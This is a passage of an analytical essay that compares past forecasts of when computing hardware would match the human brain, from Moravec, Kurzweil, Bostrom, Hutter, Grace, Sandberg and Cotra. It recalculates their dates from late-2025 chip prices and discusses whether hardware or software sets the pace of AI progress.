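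Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, is for the "Singularity", not for matching one brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, in which he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. The second figure was his estimate for all human brains combined. This rise of nine powers of ten in about 13 years would take 52 years at Epoch AI's rate.

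### Bostrom's supercomputers and Hutter's single computer

In 1998, Bostrom forecast when the world's best supercomputer would match the brain, so he did not need to specify a price. He expected it to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008. It would reach 10^17, his upper bound for the brain, in 2015 if computing power doubled every 12 months, or in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months.

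Both forecasts came true. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, and the supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. He had warned that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so the second forecast did better than he had reason to expect.

The amount of computing power required was less certain than the hardware forecasts. In the same postscript, Bostrom noted that simulating a whole brain in as much detail as the new Blue Brain project planned for a small piece of cortex would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his upper bound. LineShine, the leading supercomputer of 2026, would have to be about nine times faster on the Linpack test to reach that rate.

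In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) reported a belief behind the optimism of the time, that a single computer would match the brain in 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. He put the requirement at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s but did not say what the computer would cost. At 49% growth, $1,000 worth of chips will reach 10^15 FLOP/s in 2032 and 10^16 FLOP/s in 2037, both within that range. However, a server with eight B200 chips already performs 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which exceeds the requirement if the server counts as a single computer.

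### The price of an hour of brain-scale computing

Grace disagreed with Moravec's choice of $1,000. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than the worker it might replace. She thought someone would build human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. Using that budget in Moravec's forecast makes the date more than a decade earlier.

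She therefore converted several brain estimates into hourly costs at 2015 prices. Moravec's requirement came to about $3 an hour, Kurzweil's (10^16) to $1,000, the roadmap's spiking network (10^18) to $100,000, and its metabolic simulation to $1 trillion. She said that if Moravec's figure was correct and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

Grace assumed prices would fall tenfold every four years, and expected the roadmap's three main levels to cost $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055. The first date looks nearly right. At late-2025 prices, 10^18 FLOP/s costs about $300 an hour over five years of continuous use, including electricity. If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, that should fall to $100 in 2028. The later dates look about 9 and 14 years too early, because the difference in growth rates compounds over time.

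### Why the 2040s appear so often

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gave two dates for each level of detail, both on a $1 million budget. One is based on the price-performance trend for ordinary computers, with FLOP/s per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years, and the other on the trend for supercomputers, with tenfold growth every 3.7 years.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Commodity date | Supercomputer date as printed | Supercomputer date recalculated for $1 million |
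|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The last column is needed because the printed supercomputer dates do not match the stated budget. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula gives those dates only for a budget of $100 million, about the price of Roadrunner, the supercomputer they used as a starting point. They also advise readers to subtract 11.1 years for a $1 billion project, which would be right if the dates assumed $1 million. Because the dates actually assume $100 million, a $1 billion budget is only ten times larger, and the correct amount to subtract is 3.7 years.

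Two forecasters who both name the 2040s may have very different requirements in mind. In the printed table, that decade includes both a spiking network on ordinary computers (2042) and a full metabolic simulation on a supercomputer (2044), which needs ten million times as much computing power. Even with the corrected budget, the requirements dated 2041 and 2042 differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Dates recalculated from 2025 prices

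Buying 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million, or 10^15 FLOP/s for $1,000, requires 10^12 FLOP/s per dollar, about 11 times what a dollar bought at the end of 2025. The table gives the year in which chips reach each target at Epoch AI's central growth rate and at both ends of its 90% interval.

| Requirement in FLOP/s | Budget | 66% a year | 49% a year | 36% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $1,000 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
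| 10^15 | $1,000 | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 10^16 | $1,000 | 2035 | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10^17 | $1,000 | 2039 | 2043 | 2048 |
| 10^18 | $1 million | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 10^21 | $1 million | 2044 | 2049 | 2056 |
| 10^22 | $1 million | 2048 | 2055 | 2063 |
| 10^25 | $1 million | 2062 | 2072 | 2086 |

The growth rate hardly matters for the smaller requirements because the wait is short, but it changes the date for 10^22 by 15 years. Even that 15-year range is probably too narrow, since it assumes that a rate measured over three years will continue for decades.

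These dates assume peak speed. For brain simulations that reach only 1 or 2% of it, the dates would be ten to twelve years later. The prices also leave out the rest of the machine, and if those other parts double the cost, every date becomes 1.7 years later. A task that needs only 8-bit numbers runs about twice as fast, which makes its date 1.7 years earlier.

### How the roadmap's trend lines performed

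Chips sold at the end of 2025 exceeded the roadmap's commodity formula by a factor of nearly 40 but fell short of its supercomputer formula by a factor of about nine. The formulas use 2007 dollars, and adjusting for inflation raises the first factor to about 60 and lowers the second to about 5.5.

Rapid growth explains less of the hardware's lead over the commodity formula than it seems to. In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned a debate about whether consumer graphics chips already cost about 20 cents per billion FLOP/s in 2008. That is 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, more than twice what their formula gives for the end of 2025. If the price was right, ordinary graphics cards were already about 20 years ahead of the commodity trend when Sandberg and Bostrom published it. They recognised that a brain emulation able to run on such hardware could gain several orders of magnitude, but did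 not include this gain in their dates.

Their forecast for memory was much too optimistic. They expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes, enough for the spiking network, by 2019. In 2025 the same sum bought about 38 H100 chips, with 3 terabytes of fast memory in total. Ordinary memory is far cheaper, but at a few dollars per gigabyte, $1 million still buys only a few hundred terabytes. A buyer planning to store every synapse would therefore wait longer than the dates for arithmetic suggest.

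The next table compares the main forecasts with what happened. Where hardware has not yet reached the target, the last column gives the date it would do so at 49% growth from the end of 2025.

| Forecaster | Year | Requirement | Machine or budget | Forecast date | Actual or recalculated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | By 2030 | By early 2023 |
| Kurzweil | 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | Personal neural computer | 2012 | 2039, for $1,000 |
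| Moravec | 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2026 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10^14 | Best supercomputer | 2004–2008 | By 2005 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10^17 | Best supercomputer | 2015 or 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $4,000 in 1999 dollars | 2019 | 2034 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | 2037 |
| Moravec | 2008 | 10^14 | Typical PC | 2028–2038 | 2026, for $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10^18 | $1 million | 2042 or 2019 | 2032 |
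| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 10^22 | $1 million | 2068 or 2033 | 2055 |
| Hutter | 2012 | 10^15 to 10^16 | Single computer | 2032–2042 | 2032–2037, for $1,000 |
| Grace | 2015 | 10^18 | $100 an hour | 2027 | 2028 |

Kurzweil's forecasts are the clearest failures. His requirement of 10^16 or more was not unusual, but he expected growth to keep accelerating. Forecasters who assumed a steady growth rate, or gave a range of rates, did better.

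### When an emulation might follow

Hardware for an emulation could arrive long before the emulation itself, but Kurzweil allowed only five years between them. A list of his predictions in Computerwoche gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, 2025 for computers simulating the entire brain, and 2030 for machine intelligence matching human intelligence.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the other steps as separate sources of delay. An emulation also needs a scan of a human brain and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It therefore arrives at

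T = the latest of T(hardware), T(scanning) and T(neuroscience)

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing the uncertain quantities at random. He centred the level of detail near electrophysiology and chose budgets between $1 million and $1 billion. For hardware, he repeatedly resampled a historical price record and fitted an S-curve to each sample, so every scenario had its own ceiling. In the scenarios, serious scanning research began within the next 30 years and took about a decade. He gave neuroscience the widest spread because he saw no good way to estimate how long it would take.

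The median date was 2064, with half the dates between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% fell before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates leave out the 20% of scenarios in which hardware levelled off too soon for an emulation ever to run. Across all scenarios, only about 40% produced an emulation by 2064. The model also assumes that neuroscientists eventually solve their part of the problem.

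The result depends heavily on the price record and the type of curve. With Nordhaus's data, the median moved to 2059, but 51% of scenarios never reached an emulation. With an exponential curve, the median moved to 2115, even though that curve has no ceiling, because it followed the slower average growth of the whole record, while the S-curves captured the faster growth after 2000.

The S-curves also allowed some impossible outcomes. The 90% interval for computing per dollar in 2100 spans 37 powers of ten, and at the top of it, a dollar would buy more than 50 kilograms of matter computing at Lloyd's ultimate physical limit. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. Its most useful result may be the distinction between bottlenecks. If hardware is the last bottleneck to be overcome, people will see emulations of small animals first and have years of warning. If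 neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies of an emulation.

Evidence from small animals suggests that hardware is not the only obstacle to emulation. Emulating a mouse brain, which has 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, would take about 10^15 FLOP/s at the spiking-network level. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought almost 90 times that. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that computers could already emulate honey bees. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse or a bee, and even the 302-neuron worm remains difficult to model.

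### Whether hardware sets the pace

The main objection to all these dates is that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right software, and most of the forecasters agreed. Kurzweil wrote in 1992 that speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence, and in *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, he called the software the more controversial part of his forecast.

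Moravec gave hardware a larger role. He argued that AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS. Computing became much cheaper, but research groups had less money for each machine. After 1990 the power available to each project doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars.

The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the 1998 essay, objected that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and vision, which many AI researchers had avoided because they considered them limited by computing power. Hanson said those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster machines might not help. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would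 appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but maintained that for the time being "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

To defend this, Moravec sketched a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20, when their computers become powerful enough. If the same budget pays for only ten researchers with supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then. Hanson pointed out that the model needed a rule for how discoveries depend on researchers and computers. If extra researchers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop work and hire millions of them on the day the hardware became cheap.

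Moravec also wrote that if his assumption was wrong, people would eventually find human or animal skills that robots could not match even with enough computing power. His own forecast provides an early test. He expected robots with 20,000 MIPS to handle almost any simple household chore by about 2010. High-end desktop computers had already reached 50,000 MIPS in 2008, but the robots did not arrive. In this case the hardware came well before the software and the machinery, though this does not show that some skills are permanently out of reach.

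### The cost of training

Most of the published dates are for running a brain-equivalent program, while modern AI systems also have to learn from data. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested training robots on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones they would carry, then copying the results into each robot. A forecast of when the first such system will exist therefore has to include the computing power needed to train it as well as to run it.

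In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the brain to estimate both. Her report asks when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. For running the system, she started from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. For training, she considered several comparisons with biology. The cheapest assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a child:

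10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 FLOP

Her highest estimate of the computation needed assumes that developers have to repeat the computation done by all nervous systems during evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. Her intermediate estimates are based on how much data a brain-sized neural network would need. She combined all the estimates with trends in chip prices, spending and software to get a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

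The gap between 10^24 and 10^41 is much larger than the disagreement about the brain. At late-2025 chip prices, with chips running at peak speed for five years, 10^24 FLOP would cost about $72,000. The evolutionary figure of 10^41 FLOP would cost tens of millions of times the world's annual output.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI programs use computing so differently that the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI will need. He parodied the approach by asking whether human-level AI should arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does. In his view, the computing required depends on which methods researchers know, and a new method can change it abruptly.

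He also noted that such forecasts tend to put the event about 30 years away, no matter when they are made. The forecasts in the table above partly fit this pattern, since most put a desktop machine 18 to 40 years away. But Moravec's 1998 hardware date was about right, so a wait of that length does not show that a forecast is wrong. The criticism is stronger against dates for intelligence than against dates for FLOP/s per dollar. It also does not imply that AI must come later, because a new method could just as easily reduce the requirement.

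### What the AI systems of 2026 suggest

By late 2026, AI systems could prove major mathematical theorems and complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They run on accelerators such as the B200, each of which performs more operations per second than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Moravec expected machines to begin doing difficult intellectual work once hardware reached roughly 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, and this forecast therefore looks better than it did in 2010.

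But hardware alone was not enough. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's requirement in 2005, but nobody knew how to make it do such work. Researchers also needed new kinds of neural network, much more data and large training budgets. Today's systems remain uneven, with impressive results in mathematics and much weaker ones in some everyday physical tasks.

Some skilled work may require relatively little arithmetic. Suppose a language model uses 10^12 parameters to produce each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At 100 tokens a second, it needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is thousands of times less than the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. This is only an illustration, because companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models. Still, a system can evidently do some of the brain's most demanding tasks with far less computing than a simulation of the brain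 would need, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument.

Training has taken more computation than the comparison with a human lifetime suggests. Outside estimates put the training computation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times Cotra's lifetime figure. The largest training runs of 2025 passed 10^26 FLOP. Either developers' methods learn less efficiently than a child does, or the systems are learning far more than any one person could.
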